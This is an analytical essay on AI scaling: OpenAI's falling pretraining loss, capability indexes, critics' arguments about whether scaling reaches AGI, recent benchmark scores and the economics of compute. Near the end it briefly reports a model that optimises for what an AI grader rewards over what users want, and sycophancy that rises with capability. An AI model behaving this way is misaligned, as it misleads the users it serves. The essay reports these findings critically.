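The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives a broader measure of the change by combining results from many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4 scores 125.8 and GPT-5.2 scores 153.8, a gain of 28 points. According to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a gain of about five points has corresponded to a doubling in the length of software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a person. By that rule of thumb, 28 points would mean tasks about fifty times longer.

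Two models from 2025 show where the gains came from. GPT-4.5, released in February, was the purest test of pretraining since GPT-4. It was a much larger model with lower loss, and it was not trained to reason at length. Its reception was modest. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 scored 36.7% on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. GPT-4o, the company's standard model at the time, scored 9.3%, while o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 87.3%. GPT-4.5 also cost developers thirty times as much as GPT-4o per input token. OpenAI withdrew it from its developer service that July.

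OpenAI released GPT-5 a month later, with an ECI score of 150. Epoch estimated that it took less total training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI could then gain more from reinforcement learning on a smaller model than from pretraining a larger one. The estimate is uncertain because OpenAI does not publish the model's size or training data. If it is right, OpenAI's most important release of 2025 was much more capable than GPT-4.5 despite using less training compute.

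Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates a general speed-up in capabilities to the months when developers began using more reinforcement learning, more compute per answer and models that write out their reasoning. These changes came too close together for their effects to be separated by date alone. Progress sped up on three of Epoch's four measures, but not on WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggested that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on working under such tight limits. If so, the gains from post-training depend heavily on what developers choose to train models to do.

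OpenAI's rival Anthropic had the same experience. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, wrote on 4 December 2026 that large-scale reinforcement learning had greatly improved its models' scores on the ECI and other measures but had barely changed their loss. He concluded that loss misses much of what makes a model capable. This account of his post comes from Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report that an AI system wrote for an editor to review, so its details deserve some caution.

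OpenAI may still have learned about pretraining during those three years. GPT-4o cost far less to use than GPT-4, so some of what the company learned may have gone into making models cheaper instead of lowering the loss. The flat loss was also partly a choice, since by February 2025 OpenAI had GPT-4.5, which was better at prediction, and still built its next products on weaker base models.

The index needs similar care. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that modelling assumptions determine the size of an ECI point. It compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same improvement as going from 85 to 100. Developers also build benchmarks with current models in mind, so two measures that speed up together may share a flaw. Naam compares the index with real work. In OpenAI's own records,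 after he adjusted for faulty or ambiguous tasks, AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. Extrapolating from ECI scores gives a task length 33 times longer. The index shows that models improved greatly on tests while loss stayed flat, but a 50-fold gain on test tasks may mean a much smaller gain in office work.

### The steep fall of 2026

Two days after OpenAI published its chart, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, fitted two straight lines to it in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the earlier rate and takes about one at the later rate. The ratio depends on how one draws the lines, and METR's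 range is four to ten times, according to Techkoll.

Pachocki attributed the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investments in compute, and in smaller part to AI automating the work. For the most recent models, he added, AI had already made "meaningful design contributions". He did not say how much automation contributed. Its share matters because the steep line could continue or get steeper if AI systems are speeding up the research that produces better AI systems, but should flatten if OpenAI was catching up after a delay.

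gw argued for the catch-up explanation. It was widely believed that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and Greg Brockman, the company's president, had described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, very close to the bend in METR's plot. On this account OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research, and then ran several larger training runs in quick succession on computers it already had. gw did not claim to know that this was true, only that it was the explanation others had to beat.

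The longer record gives it some support. From GPT-3.5 in late 2022 to the model at 0.76 four years later, loss fell by 0.23, or about 0.06 a year. The rate since February 2026 is less than three times that average. It looks seven times faster than before only because loss fell so little in the years just before. GPT-4.5 also supports that reading. If GPT-5.5 only matched GPT-4.5, the first gains of 2026 returned OpenAI to a level it had reached a year earlier, presumably with a model cheap enough to sell widely.

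Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's, according to Techkoll's account of METR's update. METR thought this might be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's had been fairly flat. The two companies measure loss on different data, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared.

Capability indexes show no matching acceleration. GPT-5 scored 150 on the ECI in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later, a gain of about 16 points a year, which is close to the pace since 2024. METR's own index did not accelerate either. Changes in loss have therefore twice failed to match changes in measured capabilities, first when capabilities rose without much change in loss, and then when loss fell quickly but measured capabilities rose no faster than before.

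In a lightly reviewed note on 5 December, researchers at METR offered a hypothesis to explain this. As Techkoll summarises it, a model's test results depend on the quality of its base model and on how well it uses additional output tokens, such as a longer chain of thought. OpenAI's models got better at using additional tokens before 2026, and their base models improved during 2026. The indexes register both kinds of improvement, so a steady line could hide a change from one to the other.

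### Microsoft's 0.819

One other company, Microsoft, has reported a score on OpenAI's test. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, announced in a statement reproduced by Mowshowitz that its model MAI-2 Base had a log-perplexity of 0.819, in the "same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores can be compared directly, which is rare between laboratories, because OpenAI had let Microsoft use its test data and the two companies split text into tokens in the same way.

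Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) calls what is presumably the same model MAI-Base-2. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which it uses about 80 billion for each token, and Microsoft pretrained it on 16,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for 38 days. If each chip ran at a third of a peak speed of 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second, the run took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but it is only about twice the estimate for GPT-4, whose loss was much higher. Better data, designs and training methods must then explain much of the difference in loss, which fits Pachocki's emphasis on research. Microsoft holds a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property until 2032, so it may have used some of OpenAI's methods.

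In mid-October Microsoft was still post-training the model. Its base score already matched GPT-5.6 Sol's, but nobody knew yet whether the finished product's score would also match.

### How reliable is the chart?

OpenAI chose the test, ran it on its own models and published the results, and Microsoft is the only outside company known to have used the data. The Hindustan Times describes the test set as a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of training. A model is much less likely to have seen private code than a public benchmark, but code is only one kind of writing. Pachocki left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off the chart because their training made code a poor guide to their general abilities, and a milder version of that problem could affect later models. If OpenAI put more code into the training mix in 2026, loss on code would fall faster than loss on history or law. Raschka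 mentions the share of code as one of the things pretraining teams adjust.

The score also depends on how a model splits text into tokens. OpenAI moved from a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to one of about 200,000 for GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz relays a concern that the chart may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary contains longer tokens, so the same program needs fewer of them and each is harder to predict. For example, if GPT-4 split a piece of code into 100 tokens and had a total loss of 91 nats, it would score 0.91 nats per token. A model that predicted the code equally well but used the newer vocabulary to split it into 95 tokens would score 0.96, a difference of more than two years' progress at the rate before 2026.

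This kind of error would make 2023 to 2025 look flatter than it was, but it would not produce the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its vocabulary again. The effect can be larger when comparing models from different companies. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* compared 19 models on Wikipedia text and found that differences in tokenization shifted perplexity by up to 21.6%. Suleyman suggested that laboratories might need to report bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the text's length in bytes, so token size no longer matters.

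Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worried that the curve's shape could be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz, who reports this, doubted it but thought it possible, partly because OpenAI acknowledged that its test set was small. A small set gives noisier scores and may overrepresent a few kinds of program. But noise alone would have to push the scores of several successive models in the same direction to produce the fall in 2026, and Anthropic's curve, measured on other data, bends the same way.

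The chart also plots loss against time, and Raschka would have liked to see it against training compute. Without that, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company followed the old scaling curve further or moved to a better one. Even guessing is hard, because the floor of the loss is unknown. If the part of the loss above the floor shrinks with compute as it did in the corrected Chinchilla formula, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 13 times the compute with a floor of 0.5, and about 40 times with a floor of 0.6. OpenAI might have used either amount.

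### Did lower loss cause the new abilities?

Even a perfect measurement of loss would not establish how loss relates to solving open mathematics problems. A model with lower loss, and therefore lower perplexity, can make more mistakes. Suppose one model gives every correct token a probability of 51%. It always ranks the right token first, and its loss is 0.67. Another model gives 99% to nine of every ten correct tokens and 10% to the tenth, where it prefers a wrong token. Its loss is only 0.24, but it makes one mistake in every ten tokens, and a single mistake may be enough to ruin a proof. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves mathematically that perplexity can be an unsuitable basis for choosing between models. The paper's result does not estimate how often this happens among models as good as OpenAI's.

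Pachocki bases his case on the breakthroughs having begun once OpenAI switched to the model that scored 0.76. Mowshowitz accepted that timing but not the conclusion Pachocki drew from it, since nearly everything about OpenAI's models improves over time. The new model may also have had better reinforcement learning or more compute for each problem, and the post does not separate these factors. Pachocki also matched abilities to scores only afterwards, and with a dozen models and many abilities to choose from, he could always have found some match.

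GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 offer the closest thing to a public test of whether loss determines what a finished model can do. Their losses were similar, but GPT-5.5 was much more capable. It came out at least a year later and had very different post-training. So loss does not determine a finished model's abilities. Pachocki could reply that loss determines what a model could do with the right training, and that GPT-4.5 had abilities its post-training did not bring out. OpenAI could check this by giving several of its old base models the same modern post-training and comparing the results, but it has not published such an experiment.

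Pachocki has made one prediction in advance, that further transformative abilities will appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. If the internal model is at 0.73 and loss keeps falling at METR's recent rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about ten weeks. But he said he did not know what the abilities would be, so it will be hard to tell whether he was wrong.

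## Is scaling enough to reach general intelligence?

Critics of OpenAI often say that scaling will not lead to AGI, and its defenders often answer with the latest test scores. Neither side gets far this way, because the argument covers at least three separate claims:

- Pretraining alone is enough. A developer who keeps making models larger and training them on more text will eventually get AGI.
- The combined approach is enough. Pretraining leads to AGI once developers add reinforcement learning, longer thinking time, and tools such as web search and software that runs code.
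- Language models are a dead end. No system built around one can become generally intelligent, whatever developers add.

Hardly anyone still argues that pretraining alone is enough to reach general intelligence. In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, then a researcher at DeepMind, wrote that the game was over and everything now depended on scale. Gary Marcus (2025) quotes the remark as typical of the period in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*. OpenAI has combined pretraining with other methods since at least 2024, so an argument against pretraining alone may not apply to its strategy. For example, *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* (2026) criticises the belief in one ever-larger model and recommends agentic systems instead, which OpenAI already builds.

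At the other extreme, Bui (2025) argues in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* that current kinds of neural network cannot produce AGI at any scale. He relies heavily on philosophical arguments such as the Chinese Room, John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. The five best-known critics make narrower claims.

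| Critic | Is pretraining alone enough? | Is the combined approach enough? | Could a language model be part of AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gary Marcus | No | No, unless the tools make it a true hybrid | Yes, as one part |
| Yann LeCun | No | No | Perhaps, but not as the core |
| François Chollet | No | He doubts it, less firmly since late 2024 | He leaves it open |
| Richard Sutton | No | No | He thinks it a poor starting point |
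| Ilya Sutskever | No | No, something important would be missing | He leaves it open |

### Generalisation and world models

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, traces the problem to a weakness he described in 1998. Neural networks can be accurate on cases like those in their training data and still fail on others. In one of his examples, a network learned to copy binary numbers from even numbers only. These all end in 0, so the network put a 0 at the end of odd numbers too. A person would see after a few examples that the rule is to copy every digit. More data covers more cases, but Marcus argues that the model still hasn't learned the rule, so it will keep failing on cases nobody can predict.

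He also argues that language models lack a stable world model, meaning an internal record of what exists, what it is like and how it changes. In 2025 he pointed to chess, where models could recite the rules but then made illegal moves, as if they had lost track of the board. He does not expect lower prediction error to fix this. He argues that predicting words is not the same as comprehension, and that scaling laws are only observed patterns that might stop holding.

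Marcus wants hybrid systems, which combine neural networks with symbolic methods such as explicit rules, logic and databases. In a 2025 lecture reported by R&D World, he argued that the mind has many parts that work in different ways, while a language model relies on a single mechanism. His favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of molecules. AlphaFold 3 is largely a neural network, so it supports his case for specialised systems better than his case for hybrids.

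Marcus's evidence about scaling is mixed too. In February 2025 he gave a fair example when he noted that xAI's Grok 3 still invented facts, including an earthquake in Montana, despite using 15 times the compute of Grok 2. He later cited the disappointing reception of GPT-5, but GPT-4.5 would have been a better example because it probably used more training compute than GPT-5.

It is also unclear what would prove Marcus wrong. A language model that writes a program, runs it and reads the result is already combining a neural network with a symbolic system. In July 2025 Marcus wrote that o3 and Grok 4, which do this, had accidentally vindicated hybrid AI. On that reading, the success of OpenAI's combined approach would support his view. He may be right about the engineering, but his argument is then much less useful for predicting whether OpenAI will reach its goal.

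LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, has a more radical objection. He thinks predicting text is the wrong objective. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study drafted largely by language models under the researchers' direction, summarises his case that language models have no world model, no grounding in the senses and no capacity to plan. To plan, a system must predict what each possible action would lead to before it takes one. LeCun argues that people learn to do this mostly by watching and handling things, and that text leaves out most of what they learn that way.

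His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). A JEPA model converts its input into a more abstract summary and predicts the summary of what comes next. It can learn to predict that a car will turn left without predicting how each leaf on a nearby tree will move. A system that tried to predict every pixel of a video would use most of its capacity on such unpredictable details.

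LeCun supports this by comparing the data a large language model trains on with the data a small child takes in by sight, according to Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh*, a Vietnamese news report. A typical model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, or 60 terabytes at three bytes per token. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain two megabytes a second, the child has received about 115 terabytes (LeCun rounds this to 100), more than the model gets from a large share of the world's text.

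The calculation is weaker evidence than it seems. Much of what the eyes send is repetitive, because one second usually looks like the next, and people blind from birth learn to reason well. If the missing ingredient is visual data, a developer could also add video and keep scaling. A report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, AAAI (2025), goes further than LeCun, arguing in its chapter on robotics that even video would not teach a system how to act, because it has to try things and see what happens.

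In a January 2022 interview with Lex Fridman, LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, because no text explains it. Within about a year, language models correctly answered a question about this scenario. Text evidently contains more about the physical world than he assumed, though answering such a question is still far from being able to do a physical task such as clearing a table.

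Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, takes a middle position. He agrees with LeCun that today's models work by fast pattern completion, but thinks that general intelligence needs a large store of patterns anyway. He argues that models lack a layer on top of this store that selects the relevant patterns, checks whether the reasoning supports the answer, remembers earlier commitments and decides when to decline. In one of his experiments, every leading model he tested answered 11 instead of 5 to "8 − 3" after seeing two examples that used a minus sign to mean addition. Since such a small change in context can redirect a model, some of its failures may come from poor direction rather than a missing ability. If Chang is right, developers could add what is missing without abandoning language models.

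### Skill and learning

Chollet, a software engineer who co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, objects to how people measure intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined it as efficiency at acquiring new skills, taking into account how much a system already knew and how much practice it had. Suppose two programs each solve 90% of a set of puzzles, one after a million practice puzzles and the other after ten. They are equally skilled, but by Chollet's definition the second is far more intelligent. A developer with enough data can train a system to perform well at almost any task, so high scores on familiar tasks are weak evidence of intelligence.

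His test, ARC-AGI, is meant to remove the advantage of practice by using a different rule for every puzzle. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to keep only the largest shape. People can usually solve these puzzles without preparation.

Chollet criticised OpenAI's strategy, saying in 2024 that the company had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). He argued that language models had drawn attention away from other ideas and that leading laboratories had stopped publishing their research. That December, a preview of o3 did far better on his test than any earlier model, and he softened his view of the models. He called the result a genuine breakthrough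 but denied that o3 was AGI.

Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, thinks that intelligence consists of pursuing goals and learning from the consequences of one's actions. A language model learns to predict what a person would write, not what will happen. It has no goal in the world outside the conversation, so what happens there gives it no feedback on how well it did. An apprentice improves during the first month at work, but a model's parameters stay fixed after training, however much people use it.

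Sutton's present view fits well with his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, although R&D World cites the essay as evidence that he has reversed course. The essay argued that general methods using more compute eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Text is human knowledge, and Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake systems that imitate text. He praised Marcus's long campaign against language models, which delighted Marcus, but the two men want opposite remedies. Marcus wants researchers to build more structure into their systems, which *The Bitter Lesson* warned against.

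OpenAI can answer part of Sutton's argument, because its models already learn by trial and error during reinforcement learning. The objection that the models' parameters stay fixed after training is harder to answer.

Sutskever's criticism carries extra weight because he did much to steer OpenAI towards using more compute. He left in 2024 and founded a competitor, Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that the field was now returning to research, this time with bigger computers. He doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything.

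His main reason was that models generalise dramatically worse than people do. For example, a coding model fixes one bug but introduces another and, when told about the new one, brings back the old one. He compared such models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins prizes, but has less of a feel for the work than a friend who practised for 100. He thought developers make this worse when they choose training tasks with the benchmarks in mind.

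Chang overstates Sutskever's position by listing him among those who call language models a dead end. A few days after the interview, Sutskever clarified that scaling the current approach would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing. He had told Musk much the same in 2017. He has a stake in the question because his company has much less compute than OpenAI and would benefit if ideas mattered more.

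Sutskever and LeCun also disagree about children, with LeCun emphasising how much data a child takes in and Sutskever how little a person needs. Organisers of BabyLM, a research competition on learning language from small datasets, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens has had about 200,000 times as much language. Researchers who think vision makes up the difference have reason to train models on video, while those who think people simply learn better must look for a new learning method.

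### What the AAAI survey found

AAAI's 2025 report is the most widely quoted evidence of expert opinion. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would yield AGI.

The survey had 475 respondents. Two thirds worked mainly in academia, 19% in corporate research, and about 20% were students. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute* attributes the result to all 475, but respondents answered questions only on the themes they chose. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied systems. If the questions on AGI attracted a similar share, the 76% is a share of about 150 to 260 people, who may be those with the strongest views.

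The phrase "current AI approaches" also covers much more than language models, and it is unclear whether reasoning models or new algorithms count as scaling. Respondents could choose "unlikely" whether they thought AGI needed one more good idea or considered neural networks hopeless. Among those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8% thought that human-level reasoning would need to be at least half symbolic, so Marcus has more support among researchers than his reputation suggests.

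AAAI published the report in March 2025, before OpenAI released o3. The survey shows that many researchers, most of them academics, were sceptical then, but not how many have changed their minds since.

### What the test results refute

| Test | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | About 3% (o3, 2025) | 92.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
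| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

ARC-AGI-2 uses the same kind of grid puzzle as Chollet's original test but with harder rules. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out what each action does, discover the goal and reach it efficiently. People can solve all the games. FrontierMath Tier 4 contains research-level mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check.

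The original ARC-AGI test gives the clearest evidence against relying on pretraining alone. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in December 2024 that scores had risen only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, even though developers had scaled up pretraining enormously in those years. The o3 preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason, then reached 75.7%. Critics were right that bigger base models would not solve these puzzles at the scales anyone had tried, but o3's score supports combining pretraining with training to reason.

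ARC-AGI-3 is more informative about the critics' deeper claims. A player who works out how an unfamiliar game works and uses that knowledge to reach a goal is building and using a world model, though a very simple one. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, so it often managed this in games it had presumably never seen. That result makes it hard to argue that a system built on a language model can't plan, or can't cope with anything unlike its training. However, the games are tiny worlds with a few simple rules, and they don't test LeCun's claims about physical objects.

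The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reported two scores from the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%, obtained with different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows a model each screen of the game, keeps a record of what has happened and passes on the model's moves. The lower score came from the standard harness, which treats every company's model alike. The higher came from one that let Astra use OpenAI's own features for managing context, the limited amount of text a model can see at once. OpenAI announced the higher score and described the test as saturated because of it. The Next Web objected in a headline that the number "came from a harness, not the model". The foundation uses 62.7% to compare models, and said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

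The lower score is the right one to compare with the 30.16% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored in July. The higher score better describes what OpenAI's whole system can do, and the combined approach includes such software. But under Chollet's definition, knowledge that engineers build into a system counts against it, so it matters whether OpenAI designed these features for general use or with games like these in mind. The 37-point gap also suggests how much of the remaining difficulty lay in remembering earlier events in a game.

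Chollet can also point to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 98% on the original ARC-AGI and 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3, though both are meant to test the same thing. A person that good at the original's grid puzzles would not be helpless at the newer test's games. This supports his suspicion that models acquire skill at a format once developers have had time to work on it. But models are catching up faster, so he needs new tests more often. They took about five years to do well on the original test, released in 2019, and about sixteen months on ARC-AGI-2, while the score on ARC-AGI-3 passed 60% within six months. Chollet has said that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI. By that standard, it had not arrived in September 2026.

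FrontierMath's two scores come from slightly different sets of problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected the benchmark after finding errors in 42% of all its problems, which left 43 problems in Tier 4 instead of 50. This correction cannot explain a rise from about 5% to 97.6%, and Astra later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI (September 2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* OpenAI commissioned the benchmark and has had access to many of the problems, so some caution is warranted. But its models have since solved open problems, whose answers could not have been in the training data. Marcus's complaint in early 2025 that companies were making only mild improvements looks wrong for mathematics.

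### What the tests leave open

Reliability is the most practical of the remaining doubts, because small error rates add up over a long job. A system that gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time will finish without a mistake only 37% of the time. LeCun has used the same arithmetic to argue that long answers are bound to go wrong. His argument assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model can't correct them, but reasoning models often, though not always, notice their errors and go back to fix them. In the OpenAI records that Naam analysed, AI was fairly reliable only on short tasks.

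In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model in late November 2026, solved extremely hard problems but often failed to work out what the user wanted. He thought it was very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which was not always what the user had asked for. This is one reviewer's summary of early reactions, but it matches Sutskever's worry about models trained with the scoring in mind.

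That problem is worst where nobody can check the answer. Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, argue that language models reason deeply only in fields like mathematics and coding, which have rigorous abstractions, and generalise poorly elsewhere. They propose building explicit structures for other fields, such as a map of how medical concepts relate, and then using these to train small specialised models. Chang reports that sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user who is wrong, rose with capability across the GPT-5 models he tested, reaching 11.4% for GPT-5.1. In both works the researchers promote their own alternatives, and the models Chang names are about a year old. But results on ARC-AGI and FrontierMath cannot settle either criticism, because every task in those tests has a definite solution, so a high score is little evidence of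 skill at legal strategy or managing a team.

Continual learning is also an unsolved problem. A model can keep notes and read them later, and a developer can train a new version every few months. These substitutes may be good enough for many jobs, but they are not the same as getting better at a job by doing it. Standard tests hardly measure that ability, and they do not measure how efficiently a model learns from its training data. A model that learns a new game in a few moves may be able to do so because it was trained on more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes.

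How much these objections matter depends on the definition of AGI. Under the economic definition in OpenAI's Charter, a model that needs 200,000 times as many words as a child could still count as AGI, as long as OpenAI can obtain the words. It would fail Chollet's definition, however much work it did. So OpenAI could meet its own goal even if Chollet and Sutton are right about what its models lack. Unreliability matters even under the Charter's definition, because work that someone has to check and redo is worth much less, and a system that needs constant supervision is not autonomous.

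Sarma and colleagues suggest that the best evidence will come from training runs costing $10 billion or more. Lower loss and better scores on familiar benchmarks would do little to resolve the debate, since both sides expect them. It would be more useful to test those models on new kinds of problems, questions of cause and effect, and long tasks with many steps. If they remain brittle after such a large increase in compute, the case for a new architecture becomes much stronger.

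### OpenAI's bet on one architecture

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, a 2026 interview published by Kantrowitz, that people had long debated how far text models could go and that OpenAI had "definitively answered that question — it is going to go to AGI". By text models he meant the GPT architecture in general, which also handles speech and generates images. OpenAI had just stopped offering Sora, its video generator, because Sora belonged to a different branch of research and the company did not have enough compute for both. It kept a smaller Sora research programme for robotics, but its decision to prioritise GPT is nearly the opposite of what LeCun advises.

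Brockman's evidence was that the models had begun to do real work. He described a physicist who gave a model a problem he had been working on for some time and got a solution 12 hours later. That is impressive, but one solved problem doesn't establish the architecture's limits. Brockman was less certain when Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on text models. He replied, "Absolutely, yes," and said that one has to make a bet, which implies that OpenAI had not definitively answered the question.

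R&D World quotes him as saying that OpenAI was 70 to 80% of the way to AGI and would get there within a couple of years. He expected this AGI to be "jagged", far better than people at many tasks and worse at some basic ones, but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. This definition leaves out physical work and does not require learning as efficiently as a person, so critics who demand either are using a different definition of AGI.

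In March 2026, Altman told an audience he would bet that there was another architecture to find, as big an improvement over transformers as transformers had been over LSTMs. LSTMs were earlier networks that read text one token at a time and carried a summary forward. Transformers replaced them partly because they made better use of more compute. Altman suggested using AI to help find the next breakthrough. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, took this as an admission that scaling would not reach AGI and as a retreat from Altman's January 2025 claim that OpenAI knew how to build it.

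The headline overstates Altman's remark. He said that a big improvement probably existed, not that AGI depended on finding it, and he could expect a better design while still believing the current one is enough. The remark is also consistent with OpenAI's earlier statements, since OpenAI credited new algorithms alongside compute as early as 2019. Marcus has a point about tone, though. Altman mocked him in 2022 for arguing that scaling would not be enough and that AI needed new architectures, and someone who thinks the present design is all OpenAI needs would have less reason to hope for a replacement.

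Altman's phrase about AI's help may matter more than the part Marcus emphasised. Sarma and colleagues describe a stronger sceptical view, in which current models can't become AGI or invent the architecture that would, because such inventions need conceptual leaps that the models can't reliably make. OpenAI is betting against this view with its automated researcher. If that works, a missing idea would only delay the company until its own models found it. If the sceptics are right, people will have to find the idea, and more compute will mainly help them test their guesses faster.

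## Can the scaling go on, and who pays for it?

Even if OpenAI's methods could eventually produce AGI, the company might run short of text, chips, electricity or money first. Critics who make this argument mostly accept that scaling works, but they object that each further improvement takes several times as many resources as the last.

### Altman's three observations

Altman stated the economic case for scaling in *Three Observations*, a blog post from February 2025:

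- A model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it, chiefly training compute, data and the compute it uses to answer.
- The cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and lower prices lead to much more use.
- The social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential", so he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

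The first observation implies diminishing returns. If gains are logarithmic, raising spending from $1 billion to $10 billion buys the same improvement as raising it from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Altman presented this as good news, writing that "you can spend arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains". But the gains are only worth buying if their value keeps up with their cost, so OpenAI's strategy depends on the third observation.

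Ordinary exponential growth in value might not be enough. Suppose each step of intelligence costs ten times as much as the last. If each step multiplies the value by five, value grows exponentially but the investment eventually loses money. Under super-exponential growth the multiplier itself rises. These made-up figures show the difference:

| Step | Cost | Value, multiplying by 5 each time | Value, multiplying by 5, then 10, then 20 |
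|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1bn | $5bn | $5bn |
| 2 | $10bn | $25bn | $25bn |
| 3 | $100bn | $125bn | $250bn |
| 4 | $1,000bn | $625bn | $5,000bn |

Altman gave no measurements to support the third observation, but revenue offers a rough check. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Over the same period, the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by a fairly steady number of points a year. Altman's claim predicts this combination of accelerating revenue growth and steady gains in capability. However, the companies started from very little revenue, and customers may have been catching up with what older models could already do.

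Altman was also writing about value to society, and a developer collects only part of that. If his second observation is right and the cost of a given ability falls tenfold in a year, a competitor can soon offer that ability for a fraction of the original price, which leaves the first developer little time to recover what it spent.

### Ord's analysis of reinforcement learning

In October 2025 Toby Ord argued that OpenAI's newer ways of using compute faced a more severe version of the same problem. He started from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. One showed how the model's accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition changed as compute for reinforcement learning rose about a hundredfold, and the other showed the same for compute used in answering each question.

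A hundredfold increase in thinking time raised the score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 percentage points for every tenfold increase. Ord found a similar climb for other models and tests. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the score only from about 33% to 66%, or roughly 17 points for every tenfold increase. Getting from 20% to 80% by training alone would therefore take about twice as many tenfold increases, four instead of two, which means 10,000 times the compute.

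Ord checked this against later models. On another version of the AIME, scores rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning spanning o1 and o3. Assuming that o3 had about ten times as much of this training as o1, he found that it performed about as well as o1 would with three times as many reasoning tokens. GPT-5 improved on o3 by a similar amount.

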